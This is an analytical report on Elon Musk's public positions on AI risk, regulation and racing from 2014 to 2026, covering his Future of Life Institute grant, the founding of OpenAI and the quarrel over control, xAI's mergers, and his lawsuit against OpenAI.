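# Elon Musk's positions on AI risk, regulation and racing, 2014–2026

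## Musk's roles in AI and the question of whether he changed his mind

Elon Musk runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Since 2014 he has warned publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and for most of that time he has also funded, founded or owned companies that build it. Observers disagree about whether he changed his mind or always held views compatible with building AI.

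He was an early investor in DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory and now the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT. He left its board in February 2018. In October 2022 he bought the social network Twitter, which he later renamed X, and in March 2023 he founded xAI, which trains the chatbot Grok and offers it to users of X. He presented xAI to the public that July and called it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens,’*). Its first product followed in November. The day after Musk appeared on stage in London with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, *Elon Musk’s AI startup is about to release its tech* (Taylor, 2023) reported that a "select group" of users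 would soon get a preview. Musk also plans to put Grok into Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus.

### xAI's owners and names

xAI has stayed under Musk's control through two mergers and two changes of name. It took over X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk was on both sides of each deal: SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock-market listing, lists them as transactions "between entities under common control". Fortune (2026) gave the reported value of SpaceX and xAI together as $1.25 trillion.

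xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026. In September President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would from then on use the word "super" in place of "artificial". On 4 October an X user asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and he replied "Yes, we will make that change", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company was using the new name by mid-October. Musk ran the business under all three names, and this report uses the oldest, xAI, for simplicity.

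Musk has enough control over xAI that when it fights a law, or signs up to one, it is fair to count that as something he chose or at least put up with. SpaceX told investors in June 2026 that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, as well as being chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. The eleven researchers who founded xAI with him had all left by the end of March. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that a shareholder group complained to the regulator that the listing papers did not mention these departures. OpenAI is different because he had co-founders there whom he could not overrule.

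### Terms

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to match or overtake rivals. A company can compete without racing, for instance by selling a cheaper or more reliable product, so Musk's remark about competing with OpenAI does not by itself show that xAI was racing. However, Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, wrote that Musk had put speed before safety in his eagerness to catch and then pass Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

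A pause halts the training of models above a stated level of capability for a set time. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. Pacing is a milder measure that slows the improvement of frontier models without stopping development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed it in September 2026.

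Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. For example, a large developer might lobby for safety paperwork that it can afford but a start-up cannot. On the day Amodei published his proposal, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

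### The main events, 2014–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Musk calls AI humanity's biggest existential threat and suggests regulatory oversight |
| January 2015 | He signs an open letter on AI research and gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit |
| December 2015 | He co-founds OpenAI |
| July 2017 | He urges US state governors to regulate AI before it does harm |
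| August 2017 | He signs a letter asking the United Nations to act on autonomous weapons |
| February 2018 | He leaves OpenAI's board |
| October 2022 | He buys Twitter, later X |
| 9 March 2023 | He founds xAI |
| Later in March 2023 | He signs the letter asking for a pause |
| 12 July 2023 | He announces xAI to the public |
| 2–3 November 2023 | He appears on stage with Rishi Sunak; news of xAI's first preview follows |
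| February 2024 | He sues OpenAI |
| August 2024 | He backs SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models |
| January–May 2025 | He leads the Department of Government Efficiency in the Trump administration |
| February 2025 | He leads a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI |
| 28 March 2025 | xAI acquires X |
| 8–9 July 2025 | Grok praises Hitler on X; xAI launches Grok 4 the next day |
| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million |
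| 31 July 2025 | xAI agrees to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's AI code of practice |
| December 2025 | xAI sues California over a law on disclosing training data |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI |
| April 2026 | Musk testifies in the trial of his case against OpenAI |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX lists on the stock market and raises $75 billion |
| 12 September 2026 | Musk endorses Amodei's call for pacing with the words "Dario is right" |
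| 29 September 2026 | He attends Trump's White House meeting on AI |
| October 2026 | xAI takes the name SpaceXSI |
| 2 December 2026 | OpenAI drops its plan to withhold its models from Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought in August |

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023. Berkowitz overlooked this in writing that, before September 2026, Musk had "pointedly not joined" industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown. The omission matters because the earlier signature makes Musk's 2026 call for restraint look more like a return to a previous position than a conversion.

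### Three questions that people run together

Much of the confusion about Musk comes from treating three questions as one: how dangerous AI is, whether governments should regulate it, and whether to build it oneself. In October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) set that figure against the billions he was raising for xAI at the time. An estimate of the danger doesn't determine whether to build AI without further beliefs, so the two don't necessarily conflict, though they can look contradictory side by side.

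A person who thinks AI may kill everyone will want a regulator only if he also thinks that governments can write sensible rules and that developers in other countries won't just keep building AI anyway.

Whether Musk should build AI himself depends on what would happen if he stayed out. Safety alone favours building if his involvement would lower the chance of catastrophe. To use hypothetical numbers, someone who believes his involvement would cut the risk from 20% to 18% has a reason to build AI even if it terrifies him, while an increase from 1% to 2% would be a reason to stay out even if he considers AI fairly safe. An estimate of the danger, whether high or low, therefore doesn't tell us whether a person ought to build.

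Musk's public statements about the danger of AI look fairly steady. In 2014 he spoke of it as the biggest existential threat, and in August 2017 he called it "vastly more risk than North Korea" in a post that Fortune (2023) reprinted when he launched xAI. His July 2025 prediction that AI would most likely be good for humanity is broadly consistent with the 10% to 20% chance of disaster he gave in 2024, though it sounds softer. His 2014 wording and his 2024 percentages are not on the same scale, so they can't be compared more exactly.

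Musk's position on building AI changed considerably over the same years. He went from investing in AI to co-founding OpenAI as a non-profit, then left it and now owns xAI, which competes with it. His position on regulation has followed a separate course, and whether he wants a regulator to exist is a different question from whether he accepts a particular rule that binds xAI.

### Four readings of the record

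The simplest explanation is that Musk changed his mind: he feared AI, came to see it as less dangerous or more useful, and started a company. If so, his statements should change at an identifiable date, for a reason such as a technical result or a persuasive argument, and his warnings should fade afterwards. His estimate of the risk at 10% to 20%, about nineteen months after he founded xAI, is hard to reconcile with a change of mind about danger. A narrower change of mind, about whether to build AI, would fit that estimate, but one would then expect Musk to explain why staying out had been a mistake. His endorsement of Amodei in September 2026 would require a second change in the opposite direction, with its own reason.

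Another reading is that Musk never changed his mind and always held that AI was coming whatever anyone did, and that who built it mattered most. This leads to the counterweight argument that since somebody will build AI anyway, a person who takes its dangers seriously should build it too. Fortune (2023) quoted Musk giving a short version in July 2023. He said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, seemed to be coming, which left a choice to "either be a spectator or a participant", and spectators could do little about the outcome. He did not want a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reported the same week that he also hoped a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity.

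If Musk thinks this way, he should start or back a new developer whenever he distrusts the leading one. Two cases fit at first sight, OpenAI against Google in 2015 and xAI against OpenAI in 2023, and in May 2023 he was still complaining that Google's co-founder Larry Page had been "cavalier" about the technology. He should also favour limits that bind every developer and be reluctant to stop unless others do. Finally, xAI should be at least as careful as the companies Musk set it up to balance, since a careless competitor adds to the danger. I expect defenders of this reading to find that last point the hardest to show. At its launch xAI announced that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, would advise it, which is some evidence of care, but naming an adviser takes a company very little effort.

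Critics point to Musk's commercial interests. If his positions follow those interests, he will call for restraint when he is behind, resist rules that cost his own company money, and support a rule more strongly the more it costs his rivals. The interests are large. Before its listing, SpaceX forecast a total market of $28.5 trillion, with 93% of it in AI. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors that the European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York posed risks to xAI. If the critics are right, xAI should be fighting those laws.

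Events in spring 2023 support the critics' view that Musk acted out of self-interest, because a pause would have stalled OpenAI while a newcomer caught up. But when an interviewer asked him that May whether he should have a larger stake in OpenAI, Musk admitted to "being a huge idiot" (Fortune, 2023). If he had always followed his own interest, he probably would not have put money into a non-profit and come away with so little.

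A critic can explain any position Musk takes on a rule by self-interest, calling his support regulatory capture and his opposition self-protection. Testing that explanation requires establishing beforehand where xAI stood against its rivals and how much the rule would have burdened it, then looking for positions Musk took against his own interests. Even if his positions always matched his interests, that would not show he was insincere, since people find it easy to believe what benefits them.

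The remaining possibility is that he gave up hope of stopping AI and joined in. The best evidence is what he said when presenting Grok 4 in July 2025. He had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility of AI turning out badly, he said, and he added, according to Hetzner's report, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". On this reading, he turned to building AI after attempts to slow it failed. His calls for a pause would then stop because they seemed pointless, and resume if slowing down began to look possible again. The day in September 2026 when the heads of the leading laboratories endorsed pacing, all within nine hours, would be such a moment.

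In 2023, however, Musk founded xAI before he signed the pause letter, and by July he was already talking about artificial general intelligence as something that was going to happen. If he did give up, he did so well before the 2025 remark.

Resignation and the counterweight argument are easy to confuse because both start from the belief that nobody can stop AI. If Musk built xAI as a counterweight, he has to make the outcome better, which means spending time and money on safety even when that slows Grok down. He doesn't have that reason to invest in safety if he is resigned to AI and only wants to be there when it happens.

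## The first warnings and the 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute

### Early investments and first warnings

Musk invested in AI before he began warning the public about it. In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told him that his plan to settle Mars would work only if "superintelligent machines" did not follow people there. A colony there might protect humanity from a disaster on Earth, but not from machines that could make the same trip. Musk invested in DeepMind soon afterwards, alongside the investor Peter Thiel, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Called AI an Existential Risk for Human Civilization*, which cites a 2023 New York Times report.

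Musk explained his investment in DeepMind on CNBC in June 2014. He had also backed Vicarious, a start-up that hoped to build an artificial brain, and he said he had put money into both companies to watch the technology rather than to make "any investment return" (Weiss 2014, *Elon Musk*). A stake gives an investor some view of a laboratory's work, but it also helps pay for that work. Benzinga reports that Musk also bid for the whole of DeepMind, which Google bought for $500 million. He didn't need to own the company to watch what it was doing. The bid fits the belief that it matters who controls AI, which is where the counterweight argument starts, but it fits equally well with wanting to own a valuable company.

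Musk had invested in DeepMind and talked about the danger of AI on television before August 2014, when he recommended *Superintelligence* (2014) on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the book, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine much cleverer than people could pursue its own goals at our expense, and that we might not get a second chance to correct it. People often trace Musk's fear to the book, which may have strengthened it but did not start it.

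Musk gave his best-known warning on 24 October 2014 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answering an audience question. He said that if he had to guess, humanity's biggest existential threat was probably AI. He said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) also quotes him as "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps at the national and international level.

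Reports differ on whether the call for oversight was Musk's own opinion. The Register (2014) quotes him as saying that "increasingly scientists think" there should be oversight, which would make it a report of other people's views. Live Science and CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, both present the opinion as his own. That is probably right, and it fits his later appeals for a regulator. Either way, he did not say which body should oversee AI, what rules it should enforce or whether it should be able to stop a project.

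Musk also told the MIT audience that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon and turns out to be wrong. Anyone who later makes the counterweight argument has to explain why his own precautions will work when that man's did not.

### The January 2015 open letter

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new Boston non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Musk, a member of the institute's scientific advisory board, attended. The institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, circulated an open letter there, hoping to find common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as an existential risk and researchers who thought such talk was damaging their field's reputation.

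The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", with the aim that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. They expected large benefits and thought that AI might help to end disease and poverty. An attached document listed research questions: how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to make sure the specification is right, how to protect the system from attack, and how people can regain control if they have built it wrongly.

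Many of the people who signed the letter were building AI themselves. They included all three founders of DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI; Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory; and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Bostrom and Stephen Hawking signed too. Musk was on the early list of just over 70 names that CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) described on 11 January, and by the end of the year the letter had more than 8,600 signatures. Signing did not require developers to give anything up, so Musk's signature is evidence that he took the problem seriously, but not that he thought people should refrain from building AI.

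### The $10 million grant

On 15 January, Musk went further than the other signatories by promising the Future of Life Institute $10 million for the research. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he said he agreed with the leading researchers who were calling AI safety important.

The institute awarded the money through an open competition. Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, about fifteen times what the institute eventually awarded. Outside AI experts read the first-round proposals, the institute invited the best applicants to submit again, and a review panel decided the awards in late June 2015. Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million, which the institute had to spread evenly over three years.

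Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the grant-making organisation added $1,186,000 of its own because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's choices but less so with the process. The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had driven away some strong applicants. It thought this might be one reason the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models.

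Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was one of the reviewers and was advising Open Philanthropy at the time. He argued for eleven proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants.

On 1 July the Future of Life Institute announced 37 awards. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total as $7.1 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million. All of these totals include Open Philanthropy's share, so none of them is the amount that Musk gave. The money went out slowly. The institute spent $2.9 million on all its activities in 2015, mostly on first instalments to the 37 teams.

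In July 2018, the institute gave a second round of grants, totaling $2 million, to ten projects. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, described both rounds as part of Musk's original $10 million pledge. Together they account for at most about $8 million of it.

Some examples give an idea of the work:

- Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Existing methods assumed that people act in their own best interests, so a program observing a smoker who is trying to quit would conclude that he wants to smoke. Evans planned algorithms that allow for procrastination, addiction and bad planning.
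- Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 for systems that can tell when they have met something their designers did not foresee. Such a system would rule out unsafe actions first, and turn to a person for help, before pursuing its goal.
- The Anh Han at Teesside University received $224,747 in the second round to study what would make developers who are racing each other keep to safety agreements.

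The largest award by far, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI policy shared between Oxford and Cambridge. Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's book, but a panel made the awards and Bostrom was an obvious candidate in such a small field.

The money's effect is hard to judge. A year and a half into the first round, Open Philanthropy reported the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant-holders had organised or joined. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition before moving to Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. He thought nine more were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and that they probably would not have happened without the grants. He had little confidence in these judgements. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers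 were calling their work safety research when they would have done it anyway.

Papers are probably the wrong measure, though. In 2015 few academics worked on AI safety, and a multimillion-dollar open competition showed them that the subject was respectable and that someone would pay for it. Open Philanthropy thought this was among the main benefits, but admitted it could not tell how large the effect was.

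The grant is good evidence for the charitable view of Musk. It bought him no product and no share in any company, and most of the money went to universities and non-profits whose results anyone could use. It did bring him credit, and $10 million was a small sum for a billionaire, but the critics' view that his positions follow his commercial interests doesn't explain the grant well. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, the institute no longer takes money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would rule out a gift from xAI.

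### The meeting with President Obama

In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had met President Obama in 2015 and "really just wanted to warn him about AI". According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked whether anybody except Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety.

Musk had already told this story on Twitter by April 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported it, so he did not make it up for the trial. He wrote that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. This is still only Musk's word, and he posted it about a month after founding xAI.

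The Obama Presidential Library's *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk* lists pictures of Musk's visits to the White House on 7 April 2014 and 21 May 2015. He was therefore there in the year he gave, but the photographs don't show what he and Obama discussed. His story is plausible because he was saying similar things in public at the time, and the lack of a press report means little for a private conversation. If the story is true, he gave up a rare chance to lobby for his own companies, which would be evidence against his critics, but it is weak evidence without a second witness.

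### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, where researchers, lawyers, economists and philosophers drew up 23 principles for developing AI. GeekWire reported that Musk signed them and promoted them on Twitter the same month. Hassabis and Hawking also signed. California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018.

The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Other principles call for planning against existential risks in proportion to their likely impact, and for strict controls on systems that can improve or copy themselves. The last principle is that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity and not "one state or organization". The principles include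 no inspections or penalties, so compliance is voluntary.

### What Musk had committed himself to

Musk did not promise in anything he said or signed in these years that he would not build AI. The 2015 letter was based on the assumption that development would continue, and the people who ran the grants assumed the same. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, compared advanced AI to a rocket, which has to accelerate before anyone needs to think about steering it. Developers have good reasons to want safety research, including the commercial one that customers want products that follow instructions. DeepMind's founders signed the letter and kept building AI, which hardly anyone calls a contradiction. Musk likewise did not contradict the letter by co-founding OpenAI eleven months after signing it.

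Musk invested in AI, then became a public critic of it, then co-founded OpenAI, all within about three years. This order also makes it harder to argue that he started as a worried outsider and later changed his mind about building AI.

The race-avoidance principle is more demanding. Musk was on OpenAI's board when he signed it, so he was accepting a rule for people in his own position. The principle allows competition, and a company could in theory race while testing every model properly, but a company that is behind will be tempted to cut its testing short, even if it means well. Signatories were also supposed to "actively cooperate" with other teams, which will be difficult for a company trying to overtake them.

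Defenders can reply that cooperation takes at least two, and that Musk owed nothing to rivals who were neglecting safety themselves. That is a fair reason to refuse to delay a model when nobody else will, but a poor excuse for skipping precautions that a company can reasonably take alone, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and publishing the results. If xAI did less of this than its competitors, it fell short of what Musk signed in 2017, regardless of his earlier gifts to safety research.

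## OpenAI: the founding, the fight over control and the 2026 trial

### The founding idea

Musk helped to found OpenAI so that Google would not be the only company building advanced AI, but Sam Altman was the first of the two to make that argument in an email. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a laboratory whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation".

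Musk came to this first version of the counterweight argument through a quarrel with Larry Page, whose company had owned DeepMind since 2014. He told the jury in 2026, as he had often said before, that OpenAI would not exist if Page had not called him a "speciesist", which Axios explains as someone who cares more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. If Musk understood him correctly, a man with great influence over the leading laboratory did not much mind whether people stayed in charge. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, but he expressed a similar fear in emails at the time. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

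A second laboratory would help only if it could be expected to do better than the first, and the founders expected this mostly because of how it would be governed. In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world", and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk replied "Agree on all". In November Altman added that the laboratory would need its board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity.

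Musk's "Agree on all" also covered Altman's suggestion to hold back a planned open letter on regulation until the laboratory was running. Altman offered to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk had publicly called for regulatory oversight eight months earlier, but he was at least willing to let regulation wait while he and Altman got started.

Musk had doubts about the non-profit form from the beginning. On 20 November 2015 he wrote that it would "Probably [be] better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company). Musk was suing OpenAI when it published this email (OpenAI, 2024). Less than three weeks after writing it, though, he sent Altman a draft of the founding announcement that described a non-profit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". He also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million,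 to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

Another exchange, from January 2016, later became important in court. A correspondent had warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". Ten years later Musk claimed that he had given his money on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a non-profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. His reply to Sutskever is hard to reconcile with the first condition.

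OpenAI was racing from the start, and Musk pushed it to go faster. He told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but that he liked the odds. In February 2016 he wanted "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months, and he told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

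### 2017: the need for billions

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI was about to become much more expensive to run. A big computer cluster had previously let its owner run many experiments at once, but not larger ones, so a university group could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of processors. Sutskever thought the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way "to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

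A month later Sutskever said he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000. The hardware would cost up to $12 million, and running costs would add $5–6 million over the next year. A rich donor could have paid that. But Sutskever expected the annual hardware budget to grow exponentially, and guessed that artificial general intelligence would take under $10 billion of hardware in all. Few donors give that much, while investors might provide it if they expected a return.

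Musk accepted this reasoning. Brockman met him on 13 July and that evening told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, about the conversation. By Brockman's account, Musk had said that a non-profit was definitely right early on but "may not be the right one now". Eight days later Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this was "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman answered that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one games of the video game Dota 2, and that night Musk wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI."

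### The quarrel over control

The founders then had to agree on who would own the new company. At the end of August Zilis sent Musk notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. They were willing to give him nearly full control at first if he put in five to ten hours a week, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of artificial general intelligence if OpenAI built it. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

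The talks continued, and on 4 September Brockman and Zilis exchanged messages about Musk's terms, which included holding between 50% and 60% of the shares. He sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about that stake. OpenAI adds that he asked to be chief executive, and that he said on a call that he did not care about the equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. The account of the Mars remark comes from OpenAI's memory of the call.

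In an email on 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which he would have the right to appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would together have the right to appoint three. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly". OpenAI's summary of the email quotes only the first half of that sentence, although the full text appears below it. Musk expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably to 16, at which point his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He called 25% his "min comfort level", and added that if everyone else they had asked to join was against them, "we should probably lose".

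Musk promised to dilute his control, but he also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block a candidate, and Musk would have appointed four, so he could have kept his majority indefinitely. He may well have meant to give it up, but the others would have had to trust him to do so.

Two days after that email, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). OpenAI says Musk meant to move the laboratory into it.

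On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He had said he did not want that, but the negotiation had shown them that control mattered a great deal to him. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", which had been an argument for founding OpenAI. For the same reason, they objected to an arrangement under which Musk himself "could become a dictator". They also told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motive.

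Musk replied within ten minutes: "Guys, I've had enough." He told them they could either leave and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, since otherwise he was "just being a fool" who gave them free money to create a start-up. Altman wrote back that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

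### Tesla and the exit

OpenAI was still short of money. By January 2018 its leaders were considering a sale of digital tokens, which Musk rejected because he thought it would ruin their credibility. On 31 January he wrote in an email that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". According to OpenAI's timeline, he said that it would fail unless it merged into Tesla, but in the email he named two possible remedies: a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of AI at Tesla. He added, "Perhaps both simultaneously".

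According to OpenAI, Musk proposed moving the laboratory into Tesla after the 2017 talks broke down. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had helped recruit from OpenAI to Tesla, also suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding its research from car sales. Karpathy thought OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He argued that publishing research without being able to compete "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded Karpathy's message to Sutskever and Brockman, saying Karpathy was "exactly right". Even with Tesla, Musk wrote, "the probability of being a counterweight to Google is small. It just isn't zero."

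Brockman had meanwhile sent Musk a different plan, which was to expand OpenAI, try to keep it a non-profit, and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". A few hours later, Musk commented on Karpathy's proposal. He wrote about catching Google and did not mention safety.

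The staff did not want to work for Tesla, and Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. According to Judd Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026), he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was also developing AI. OpenAI's account, which is compatible with this one, is that he told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla because only Tesla could raise enough money for it.

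OpenAI kept Musk informed afterwards. In March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was working on a way for companies to invest with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in. In April Altman sent him OpenAI's draft charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to artificial general intelligence first. Musk replied, "Sounds fine". In December he wrote that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 Altman sent him the announcement of a new "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Musk asked only that OpenAI state explicitly that he had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI says it offered him shares more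 than once and he declined, and a 2022 message from Zilis confirms that he refused at least once.

### What Musk gave

*Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. That was far less than the $1 billion commitment he had backed in 2015, and less than the $100 million he claimed in a 2023 post on X. Under questioning, Musk said he had given $38 million in "strict monetary terms" but had also contributed his ideas and reputation. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Without me, it would not exist."

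That is a fair claim about the first two years, when he helped recruit Sutskever and lent the project his fame. Over a longer period he was one donor among several. Fortune (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, Musk gave less than $45 million and others gave more than $90 million, which would make his share under a third. Still, he received no equity in return, and by the time of the trial OpenAI was valued at $852 billion.

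### Two accounts of the break

OpenAI says Musk agreed to a for-profit company, demanded to own and run it, and left when the others refused. In its counterclaims against him, OpenAI (2025) said that he then set out to build a competitor that would take the lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". The first part of this account is well documented. Messages from July to September 2017 show his support for a for-profit, the size of the stake he wanted and his plan for the board, and the company he registered is on the public record. OpenAI inferred his motive, and it had obvious reasons to do so.

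Musk testified that his majority was always meant to shrink as new investors came in, and compared it to his stake in Tesla, which has fallen to around 15% over two decades. OpenAI answers that he never gave any assurance that he would give up control of the board. By his account, the others broke their agreement and really wanted a for-profit in which they held as many shares as possible. His email of 13 September supports him on the dilution, at least as a statement of intent. There is surprisingly good evidence for his claim about the others' motives in their own letter, where Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had "allowed the idea of financial return" a few years off to drive their decisions.

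The documents that best support Musk's case date from the days after the break. He told the others to commit to the non-profit, and Altman agreed at once. On 22 September Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it and knew they would have to give a guarantee. Eighteen months later OpenAI had a for-profit arm. A donor could reasonably feel cheated by that, but Musk had heard about the new structure a year before it was announced, and the published emails contain no protest from him at the time. His first recorded complaint is a text message to Altman in October 2022, when OpenAI was reported to be valued at $20 billion. He called what had happened "a bait and switch" and said he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding", the terms an investor would use for a start-up.

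### The trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 and later added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer in its early for-profit years. According to AI Law Wiki, he began with 26 claims and had two left after dropping the fraud claims days before the jury trial. He still claimed that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust (a binding duty to use his gifts for their intended purpose) and had unjustly enriched themselves. He sought as much as $134 billion in damages, by Bloomberg Government's figure, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the restructuring that OpenAI had completed in October 2025.

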